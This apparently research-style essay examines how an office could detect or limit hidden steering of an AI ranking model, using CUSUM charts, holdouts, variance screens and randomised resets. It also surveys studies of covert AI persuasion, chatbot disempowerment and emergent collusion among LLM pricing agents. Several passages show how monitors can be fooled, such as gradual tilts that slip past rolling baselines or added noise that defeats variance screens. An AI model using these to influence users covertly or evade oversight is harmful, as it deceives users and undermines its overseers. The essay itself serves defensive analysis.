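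Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, the office can make false alarms much rarer with a modest increase in delay. Cutting them to one in 7,400 weeks lengthens the delay from 20 weeks to about 32.

If the bribed engineer can see the chart, he could favour A heavily when the running total is near zero and stop when it nears 108. But if the total never passes 108, A's wins above 500 can't exceed five a week plus a one-time allowance of 108, however he times them. So in the long run he can take at most half of what he took before.

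These figures assume that each week's luck is independent of the last. In an example by Bourazas, a chart that should give a false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38 when neighbouring periods have a correlation of 0.5. Awards could be correlated like this if A's best bid writer stayed for a year and then left. The usual remedy is to predict each period from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors. That works if the earlier periods had no tilt.

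### A baseline that learns

So far the office has known that A's fair share is 50%. A real office would have to estimate it, most easily from recent awards. It could compare each quarter with the one before, which would allow for gradual market changes without anyone having to study them.

Comparing each quarter with the one before would also allow a gradual fraud. Suppose the engineer raises A's share by 0.05 points a week, so that its average share rises by 0.65 points from one quarter to the next. The difference between two quarters has a standard error of 0.62 points, so with a limit of three standard errors the office has about a 2.5% chance of noticing in a typical quarter. After 100 weeks, A is winning 55% of the contracts and has gained about 2,500 extra contracts, worth $126 million, while the chance of an alarm over the whole period was only about 15%. If the engineer then stops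 raising the share, later quarters will be compared with a baseline of 55% and will look normal.

The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of chart. A CUSUM chart that compared every week with a fixed 50% would raise an alarm after about 30 weeks, when the tilt was around 1.5 points.

### What a better comparison costs

The easiest remedy is to measure A's share over a year that the office believes was clean and use that figure as a fixed baseline. A tilt that began before that year stays hidden. Even a clean year gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.22 points. If the baseline is too low by that much, false alarms come about every 210 weeks instead of every 740, and if it is too high by the same amount, a one-point tilt takes 30 weeks to find instead of 20.

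A frozen baseline also goes out of date. If A opens a better factory and starts to win 52% of the contracts on merit, the chart will give an alarm after about eight weeks and keep giving alarms until someone resets it. Somebody then has to decide whether the change is legitimate, and the engineer could influence that decision by offering advice.

Independent measurement can help with that decision. Officials could score the bids for price and quality themselves, predict how many contracts A deserves, and chart the difference between the predicted and actual numbers. This takes skilled staff, and the prediction will miss things that officials find hard to score. The method also fails if they fit the prediction to past awards that the model made, because the prediction would then include the tilt.

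With a random holdout, which officials rank without the AI, the office doesn't need to predict anything. Any honest improvement in A's bids should raise its share in the holdout as well as in the other contracts. The cost is noise, because the office is now comparing two uncertain figures:

| Comparison | Standard error of the weekly figure (percentage points) | Average CUSUM delay for a one-point tilt |
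|---|---|---|
| Known fair share of 50% | 1.58 | 20 weeks |
| Holdout of 500 contracts a week | 3.16 | 55 weeks |
| Holdout of 100 contracts a week | 5.27 | 106 weeks |

An office that holds out half its contracts loses much of the benefit of having an AI, but holding out only a tenth means waiting two years for an answer. The officials also have to rank the held-out bids well on their own, before seeing the AI's ranking. If the tilt arose by drift, with no one controlling it, they may have absorbed the model's bias towards A's prose from years of reading its rankings. Both groups of contracts would then lean towards A, and the gap between them would be close to zero. Even so, a holdout is probably the best of these remedies for a large office, since it is the only one that doesn't depend on knowing the fair share.

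### Thousands of charts

An office that doesn't know whom a tilt favours has to watch more than A's share. If it runs 1,000 charts, each averaging one false alarm every 740 weeks, it gets about 70 false alarms a year. To get back to one false alarm every 740 weeks across all the charts, it has to raise the limit on each one. The average delay in detecting a one-point tilt then rises from 20 weeks to about 55, a moderate increase for running a thousand charts instead of one.

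Alternatively, the office could accept some false alarms and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Halme and Koivunen recommend this for large systems where each alarm calls for its own response. For an office with two investigators, the share of alarms that are real matters more than the number of years between false ones.

Detection speed also depends on how the office divides its data. Suppose the contracts fall into 20 categories of 50 a week. If the engineer takes all ten extra contracts in one category, A's wins there rise from 25 to 35 a week, and even a Shewhart chart for that category would give an alarm in just over two weeks on average. If he spreads them evenly, each category gains only half a contract a week, and watching the total works better. Halme and Koivunen found the same trade-off in simulations with 100 data streams,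 where the methods that were quickest when one stream changed lost their advantage when many did. They suggest running a method suited to each case side by side.

English hospitals provide a real example on this scale. Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have used CUSUM charts to look for unusually high death rates. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes a system covering about 135 hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, for a total of more than 16,000 charts. A statistical model uses each patient's age, diagnosis, other illnesses and several other factors to estimate their risk of death, and the chart adds up the differences between these estimates and what happened. Early on, the system played a critical part in starting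 the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

The Imperial team set the limit so that each chart had only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. Across all the charts, that still meant about 49 false alarms over three years. The system produced 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013, so up to 19% of them may have been due to chance.

An alert also doesn't show what caused it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* points out that a signal shows a change in the rate of an outcome, not necessarily worse performance, and recommends checking the data first. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) examined 154 alerts that the hospital regulator pursued. In 69% of them, the trusts found care they could improve. Another 14% resulted from errors in how hospitals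 had coded their records, and in 11% the trusts found nothing to improve.

The 69% is encouraging but hard to interpret. The trusts investigated themselves, and anyone who reads two dozen patient files closely may find something to improve in almost any hospital. Nobody ran the same review at hospitals without alerts. The trusts thought failings might have affected patients in 25% of the cases. Deaths did fall sharply after alerts, but Cecil and colleagues accept that some of the fall could be regression to the mean, since a chart is most likely to raise an alarm after a run of bad luck.

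The people who respond to an alert can add more delay than the statistics do. A typical alert letter went out 15 weeks after the deaths had crossed the limit, and reviews of patient files took a median of a year. The regulator also pursued only 44% of alerts from trusts that had received one for the same condition in the previous 12 months, compared with 79% of other alerts. There may be good reasons for this, such as an investigation already under way. But a persistent tilt would also produce repeated alerts, and staff could easily come to assume that they contained nothing new.

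### When a record is too smooth

All these charts test whether the average is in the wrong place, but the office can also check whether A's total is suspiciously steady from week to week. With a fair model, A's weekly total has a standard deviation of 15.8 contracts. The standard deviation measured over a year should fall between about 12.7 and 18.9 in 95% of years, and a value of 8 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A fixed bias towards A barely changes the variation, so this check can reveal only a controller that makes corrections.

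Competition authorities have tried something similar against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, studied firms that had rigged their bids to sell frozen perch to the US military. They compared prices before and after the conspiracy collapsed:

| Price of frozen perch | During the conspiracy | After it collapsed | Change |
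|---|---|---|---|
| Average, per pound | $3.54 | $2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation | $0.078 | $0.283 | +263% |
| Standard deviation divided by average | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |

The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but its standard deviation rose by only 52%, too little to explain the change. We might expect a cartel's prices to be smooth because its members have to agree on every price change, which is troublesome, and may pass on only part of a change in costs to avoid making customers suspicious.

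Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then used the ratio in the last row to look for cartels among more than 260 petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They searched for neighbouring stations with high, steady prices and found none. The highest ratio at any station was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the ratio for perch had more than quadrupled.

One cartel is weak evidence for a general rule, and prices just after a cartel collapses may be more volatile than in ordinary competition. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues couldn't say whether Louisville's stations were competing or the screen had missed a cartel. They were also unsure that screening was a good use of an authority's time. They recall that a US Justice Department unit spent six years in the 1970s investigating identical bids in government auctions without uncovering any conspiracies. The economics consultancy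 Oxera (2018) lists stable prices as a marker of collusion but warns that changes in technology or firms leaving the market can make a market look collusive when it isn't.

Manipulation may also be easier to disguise in software than in a cartel. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues argue that cartel members would find it costly to hide from a variance screen because they would have to coordinate extra price changes. An engineer who controls a ranking model can add random variation to A's share with a line of code.

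### Madoff's steady returns

Bernard Madoff ran a fraudulent investment business that paid old investors with new investors' money until it collapsed in December 2008. In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) examined a fund that channelled money to him. From December 1990 to October 2008, the fund reported an average return of 10.59% a year with a volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) of 2.45%, while the S&P 500 index of American shares returned 9.64% with a volatility of 14.28%.

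Madoff claimed to buy shares and use options to limit both losses and gains. Bernard and Boyle simulated this strategy with historical prices. Their first simulation returned 11.68% a year, which made Madoff's average look plausible, but the simulated volatility was 10.72%, more than four times what he reported. More realistic option prices cut the simulated return by about five percentage points a year, so even the average was doubtful. An investment manager whose firm had sold a similar product also thought it impossible for the strategy to have only three losing months out of 87. The manager said so while Madoff was still in business, in a document that is now an exhibit of the SEC, the US financial regulator.

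Madoff's returns were suspicious because they were far too smooth for the method he said he was using. Smoothness alone didn't set them apart. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* compared his fund's record up to February 2001 with those of 41 others. His fund would have had the third-lowest standard deviation, behind two funds that also tried to avoid market swings.

RiskData's *The Madoff Case* (2009) shows how many innocent funds a crude screen can flag. RiskData, which sells risk software, first ranked funds by the Sharpe ratio, the return above a safe investment divided by volatility, and had to flag 78 funds to catch six linked to Madoff. With its own measure, the bias ratio, it had to flag only 20 to catch the same six. The bias ratio compares the number of small gains with the number of small losses. However, RiskData chose this example after Madoff's fraud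 had been exposed.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing algorithms can reach prices above the competitive level even when no one designed them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion". It is close to drift without a controller, because customers pay too much and there may be no culprit.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that this can happen in simulations. Their algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most profit. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the research as showing that such programs can settle on high prices even though they learn independently and never communicate. Firms that use language models don't need the long training that Q-learning requires. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing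 agents built on language models also reached high prices in simulations without being told to collude.

Sellers may not even need to learn to punish rivals for prices to end up high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that this can happen when sellers fit the wrong model of demand and then set the price that is best under that model. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, which harms consumers without any agreement between the parties.

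Evidence from real markets is scarcer. In a 2024 study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used pricing algorithms, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted an algorithm. One would expect this if the algorithms had weakened competition, and it is hard to explain as one station getting better at setting prices. But the estimate would be wrong if the method mistook some other change for adoption.

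A variance screen, which looks for unusually stable prices, may miss this kind of harm. Cartel prices are stable partly because people find it hard to agree on changes. Software can reprice every few minutes without needing such agreement, so its prices could move all day and still be too high on average.

### Good managers have smooth records too

Shewhart invented his chart to help factories make their output more regular, so a steady record may just mean that someone has made the process more regular. Suppose that in the purchasing office, A supplies the same 250 routine items every week, B supplies another 250, and only the remaining 500 contracts are close contests. The standard deviation of A's total would fall from 15.8 to 11.2 contracts without anyone steering the awards.

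Hidden controllers are also presumably rare. Suppose that 1% of offices have one, and that a screen flags 80% of those offices and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 offices, it would flag 80 with a hidden controller and 495 without. A flagged office would therefore have about a 14% chance of having a hidden controller, which is high enough to justify asking for its payment records but far too low to accuse anyone.

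## What gradual influence by AI has been measured?

Award figures can show that decisions have shifted, but not whether AI changes the people who use it. Researchers have studied that directly, by classifying real conversations and by running experiments. Their results bear on four claims:

1. AI can shift what people think or do.
2. AI in ordinary use does shift them.
3. The shifts add up over months of use.
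4. Somebody is steering them.

There is strong evidence for the first claim, some for the second and very little for the other two.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

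A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. Claude might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them (reality distortion), rule on who is right in a quarrel (value judgement distortion), or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word (action distortion). One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

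| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk is highest in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

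More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation mild would also be within one level on all but the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for harm from actual harm. They compare the potential to the position of a patient whose doctor controls both the prescriptions and the explanation of the illness, which is dangerous only if the doctor misuses that control. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the study had no comparison group, and some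 of those users might have acted the same way without Claude.

The study could also miss the subtlest influence. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a LessWrong post about the study, asked how many chatbots give good advice that subtly erodes people's habit of deciding for themselves, and suggested that this might describe most conversations. That is a guess, but the study's ratings wouldn't show whether it is right. The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS doesn't count as disempowered.

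The researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common, but this explains only part of the rise, because the share also grew within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the increase built up over months. The rise could also reflect a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

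Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. It stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, so a company that relied only on satisfaction scores would count some of the worst cases as successes.

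This could be a problem for training, since developers train models partly on what people prefer. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so this preference model wouldn't have made the problem much worse or fixed it.

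*Who's in Charge?* is reasonable evidence that ordinary use of AI sometimes influences people. It can't show whether that influence accumulates, because it examined each conversation separately. It also gives no sign of a controller. Users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts themselves and Claude provided them, which looks much more like drift than deliberate control.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

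OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months before that sample, estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. (Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counts those separately.) According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so the three percentages represent about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

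Such rare conditions are hard to count. If the true figure for psychosis and mania were 0.03%, a detector that found all of those users but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of everybody else would report about 0.07%, more than double the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures include some false positives and warns that later figures may not be comparable. A regulator who set a tolerance for this harm would therefore have trouble telling a real increase from a change in the detector.

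The figures describe users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on it, but they show that a developer can measure an ongoing condition across hundreds of millions of people if it chooses to.

### Writing assistants with opinions

Randomised experiments can measure an AI's influence because chance decides who gets the biased AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that more than 1,500 people took part. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to produce a paragraph supporting the assistant's side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Most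 didn't realise that the assistant had affected their writing. Even when its suggestions opposed their own view, only 30% noticed the slant.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect. About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their views shifted too.

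In the second experiment, participants gave their views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before writing with a biased assistant. After the writing task, their views had moved towards the assistant's. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

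*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one way AI might gradually influence people's opinions. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they chose from, and the selection as a whole leaned one way. The study doesn't prove that this is what changes people's opinions.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can shift people's views without their noticing, but they don't show that existing email autocomplete does so, because the researchers made their assistants heavily biased and chose the topics.

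### Biased advice on a budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot's political bias affects people's decisions. Participants were 299 American Democrats and Republicans, who imagined they were a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant drafted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot, and then made a final decision. The researchers had secretly made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral.

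On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points and public safety's by 3.0. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Participants typically exchanged only about five messages with the chatbot.

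The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices. An auditor checking each reply for manipulative tricks would have found little difference between the biased chatbots and the neutral one.

In a separate task on obscure policies, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on topics that liberals usually support. Nobody had told it to do this, and people may have just learned something about policies they barely knew. A shift in users' views is therefore poor evidence that somebody intended it.

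Fisher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and measured only immediate effects. The participants were spending imaginary money, so real officials might be harder to influence.

### Persuasion in the open

The largest trials have tested chatbots that argue openly for a position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments on 76,977 people with 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both had larger effects than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model, though Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that each tenfold increase in computing power still raised persuasiveness by about 1.6 percentage points. The effect of instructions is worrying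 because a bribed engineer could change them in minutes. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so fact-checking might catch some attempts.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. But Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the result would apply to real politics.

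*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. AI changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. A chatbot would have to give up that advantage to go unnoticed.

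### Eight weeks of stealth

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing quiet control. They built their own chatbot service and let people get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

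| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect was about a tenth of the other, and the one-point shift in support could easily be due to chance. The effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, and the share reached 60% by the end. If the stealth chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, its effect on those who saw a mention was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small. The chatbot also had to keep its remarks brief and natural, so it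 couldn't present large amounts of information.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a company that wanted to change many minds would have to persuade people openly, and they would notice. This is convincing for politics. Their study is the best available evidence on what a steered chatbot would do in ordinary use, and it suggests the effect would be small.

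The study is less reassuring about other uses of AI. In a side experiment before the main trial, the researchers told users to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly instructed it to argue in favor of social media to some of them. This shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the stealth effect on basic income. Hidden persuasion worked reasonably well when users were already discussing the subject. A political chatbot has that opportunity only when its subject comes up, but the purchasing office gives its model 1,000 pairs of bids to rank every week.

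### How long effects last, and whether warnings help

The effects fade, but not immediately. Three weeks after the social media conversations, 60% of the effect remained (0.101 of 0.168 standard deviations). About a third of the shift in the election study lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people's moral judgements hadn't shifted back at all after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants. A controller who wanted a lasting change would probably have to keep influencing people.

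Warning people about an AI's bias has mostly failed to reduce its influence on them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about their writing assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people given a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but their views seemed to shift as much as those of people who didn't. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

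In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' views on policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Readers who saw the messages labeled as AI-written moved about one point less than those who saw them labeled as human-written, a difference that chance could explain.

A more hostile warning worked better, but it made people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced the corrections' effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so the purchasing office shouldn't expect reminders that the AI might be biased to protect it.

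### Do the shifts add up?

Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and found no sign that the stealth effect grew. This result is useful, but it is a weak test of whether the effect builds up over time, because the typical person in the stealth group saw basic income mentioned in only two or three conversations over eight weeks, with much of that exposure near the end.

A laboratory study gave people much more exposure to AI influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each decision. They changed their minds in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased. This is evidence that the influence accumulates, though the task was artificial and participants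 had little reason to care about the right answer.

*Talk2AI* (2026) points out that most research on persuasion measures the effect of a single exposure. It provides a set of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with the same model for four weeks, for other researchers to analyse.

Some evidence on skills comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop. If the doctors did lose some skill, hospitals that tracked only examinations with the AI would have missed it.

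AI can also make people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were also more alike than those people wrote without AI. The experiment did not test whether AI has the same effect on officials' decisions.

### Who was steering?

In the experiments with biased chatbots, the researchers introduced the bias themselves. The experiments show what someone who controls a chatbot could achieve, but they aren't evidence that any company or AI is trying to influence users this way.

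Velez and colleagues begin with a real case from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. If that is accurate, somebody steered a widely used AI without permission, but so clumsily that users noticed at once.

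A subtler attempt would be very hard for outsiders to detect. A study using Velez and colleagues' design would need about 5,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. It would also need a comparison group that uses an unaltered version of the chatbot, like the holdout in the purchasing office. Only the developer of a commercial chatbot can easily provide that version, and the person steering the chatbot may work for the developer.

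## What limits hidden control when detection fails?

Even if the purchasing office never learns whether anyone is steering its model, it can make steering unprofitable. It could install a clean copy of the model every few months. Anyone who had corrupted the old copy would then have to start again, and supplier A wouldn't bother if that cost more than the control was worth.

How often the office should do this depends on the resources each side has to spend. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues studied the question as a game in *FlipIt* (2013). Three of the paper's four authors worked for RSA, a security company that had suffered a stealthy break-in.

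### A game of hidden takeovers

A defender and an attacker compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Each has a button that, for a fixed cost, gives them control, whoever had it before. Neither sees the other press, so a player finds out who held the resource only by pressing. A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of pressing.

Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, and neither knows the other's timing. Costs are in days of control: d for a defender's move and a for an attacker's. The defender moves at rate p and the attacker at a rate q that is no higher. The attacker then moves in a fraction q/p of the defender's intervals, and on average holds the resource for half of each of those. The benefits are

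Attacker: q/(2p) − aq

Defender: 1 − q/(2p) − dp

The attacker's benefit equals q × (1/(2p) − a), which is the number of attacks multiplied by the average profit on each. He should attack more often if that profit is positive and stop if it is negative, but if he stopped, the defender would slow down and attacking would become profitable again. Both paces are therefore stable only when the profit is zero, which gives p = 1/(2a). The defender's best pace satisfies q = 2dp², so q = d/(2a²). This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing pace alone, and it holds when d is smaller than a.

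If a reset takes resources worth one day of control (d = 1) and an attack takes resources worth ten (a = 10), the defender resets every 20 days and the attacker moves every 200. Each attack gains the attacker ten days of control on average, which only offsets the resources it used. He holds the system 5% of the time for a net benefit of zero, while the defender's net benefit is 0.90.

The defender can do better still by announcing a slightly faster reset schedule and keeping to it. If resets come every 19 days, an attack gains only 9.5 days of control but uses resources worth ten days, so a rational attacker gives up and the defender's benefit rises to about 0.95.

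### Why the timing should be random

Defenders can safely announce how often they reset the system only if the attacker can't work out when each reset happens. Attackers often can, for instance by noticing when a stolen password stops working. The attacker then strikes right after each reset and controls the system until the next one.

The remedy is to make a reset equally likely at every moment, so that knowing when the last one happened doesn't help an attacker predict the next. The table uses the same costs and assumes the attacker learns when the last reset happened.

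| Defender's resets | Attacker's share of control | Attacker's benefit | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 days exactly | Almost 100% | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| At random, every 20 days on average | 48% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Every 9 days exactly | 0% | 0 | 0.89 |
| At random, every 9 days on average | 0% | 0 | 0.89 |

Resetting a system on a fixed schedule works as well as resetting it at random if the resets are frequent enough, but it fails badly if the defender misjudges how long an attacker must control the system to make an attack worthwhile. If the defender resets every nine days because he thinks the attacker needs ten days of control to break even, but the attacker needs only eight, the attacker controls the system almost all the time. With random resets that average nine days apart, the attacker controls it about 26% of the time.

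### Evidence from passwords and keys

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied the game to company email accounts, whose passwords most organisations changed every 90 days. They assumed that control of an account was worth $2 a day, that a reset cost the defender $17 in staff time, and that stealing a password cost the attacker between $4 and $30. A fixed 90-day schedule would leave an attentive attacker in control almost all the time. If stealing a password cost $20, random resets every ten days on average would drive attackers away, but they would cost the defender $1.70 of the account's $2 daily value. If it cost $4, the defender's best choice would be to reset about every 289 days, which would leave the attacker in control most of the time.

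No reset schedule can do much to protect a system that is easy to capture and hard to reset. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend making resets easier and capture harder. A company can run its servers as virtual machines, which staff can restore from a clean image within minutes. It can also split a secret across several servers, so that an intruder has to capture them all.

The example with cryptographic keys is more encouraging. A thief spends $10,000 to steal 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to him, so he needs three months to recover his costs. Replacing every key at least that often costs the company about $4 per key per year and protects documents worth $200.

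These calculations use rough prices, and field evidence on passwords suggests the opposite. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied more than 7,700 accounts to see whether a new password keeps out someone who knew the old one. They concluded that their results called the practice of requiring regular password changes into question. People tend to choose a new password that resembles the last, so the change may not keep an intruder out. The US guideline by Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2025), *Digital Identity Guidelines*, now forbids organisations that follow it from requiring periodic changes.

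### Resets at the purchasing office

Suppose A makes a 10% profit on its contracts, so its ten extra contracts bring in $50,000 a week in profit. If corrupting the model costs $500,000 in bribes, A needs ten weeks to recover the money. The bribes don't pay if the office restores a clean model at random times, on average at least once every ten weeks.

FlipIt treats control as all or nothing, a rule that *BG-FlipIn* (2025) states explicitly, so an attacker in the game can't choose to take less. The attacker at the office can choose a smaller tilt, but it takes longer to repay the same bribe. A half-point tilt needs 20 weeks, compared with five for a two-point tilt. Resets therefore work best against the small tilts that statistical charts take longest to find. The office's CUSUM chart alone would find a two-point tilt in about seven weeks on average. With random resets as well, the tilt would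 last only about four weeks.

Resets make quiet control less valuable but an open grab for control more tempting, as frequent replacement did in the earlier incentive model. That tradeoff is probably good for an office that can call the police to stop a grab, but worse where a successful grab would be irreversible.

The office could also rotate suppliers, or run models from two developers and send their disagreements to an official. With two models, A would have to corrupt both to redirect a contract without human review. FlipThem, an extension of the game that *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes, covers attackers who must capture several resources at once. But the models might disagree often in close contests, and using two would offer little protection if both had learned from the same poisoned data.

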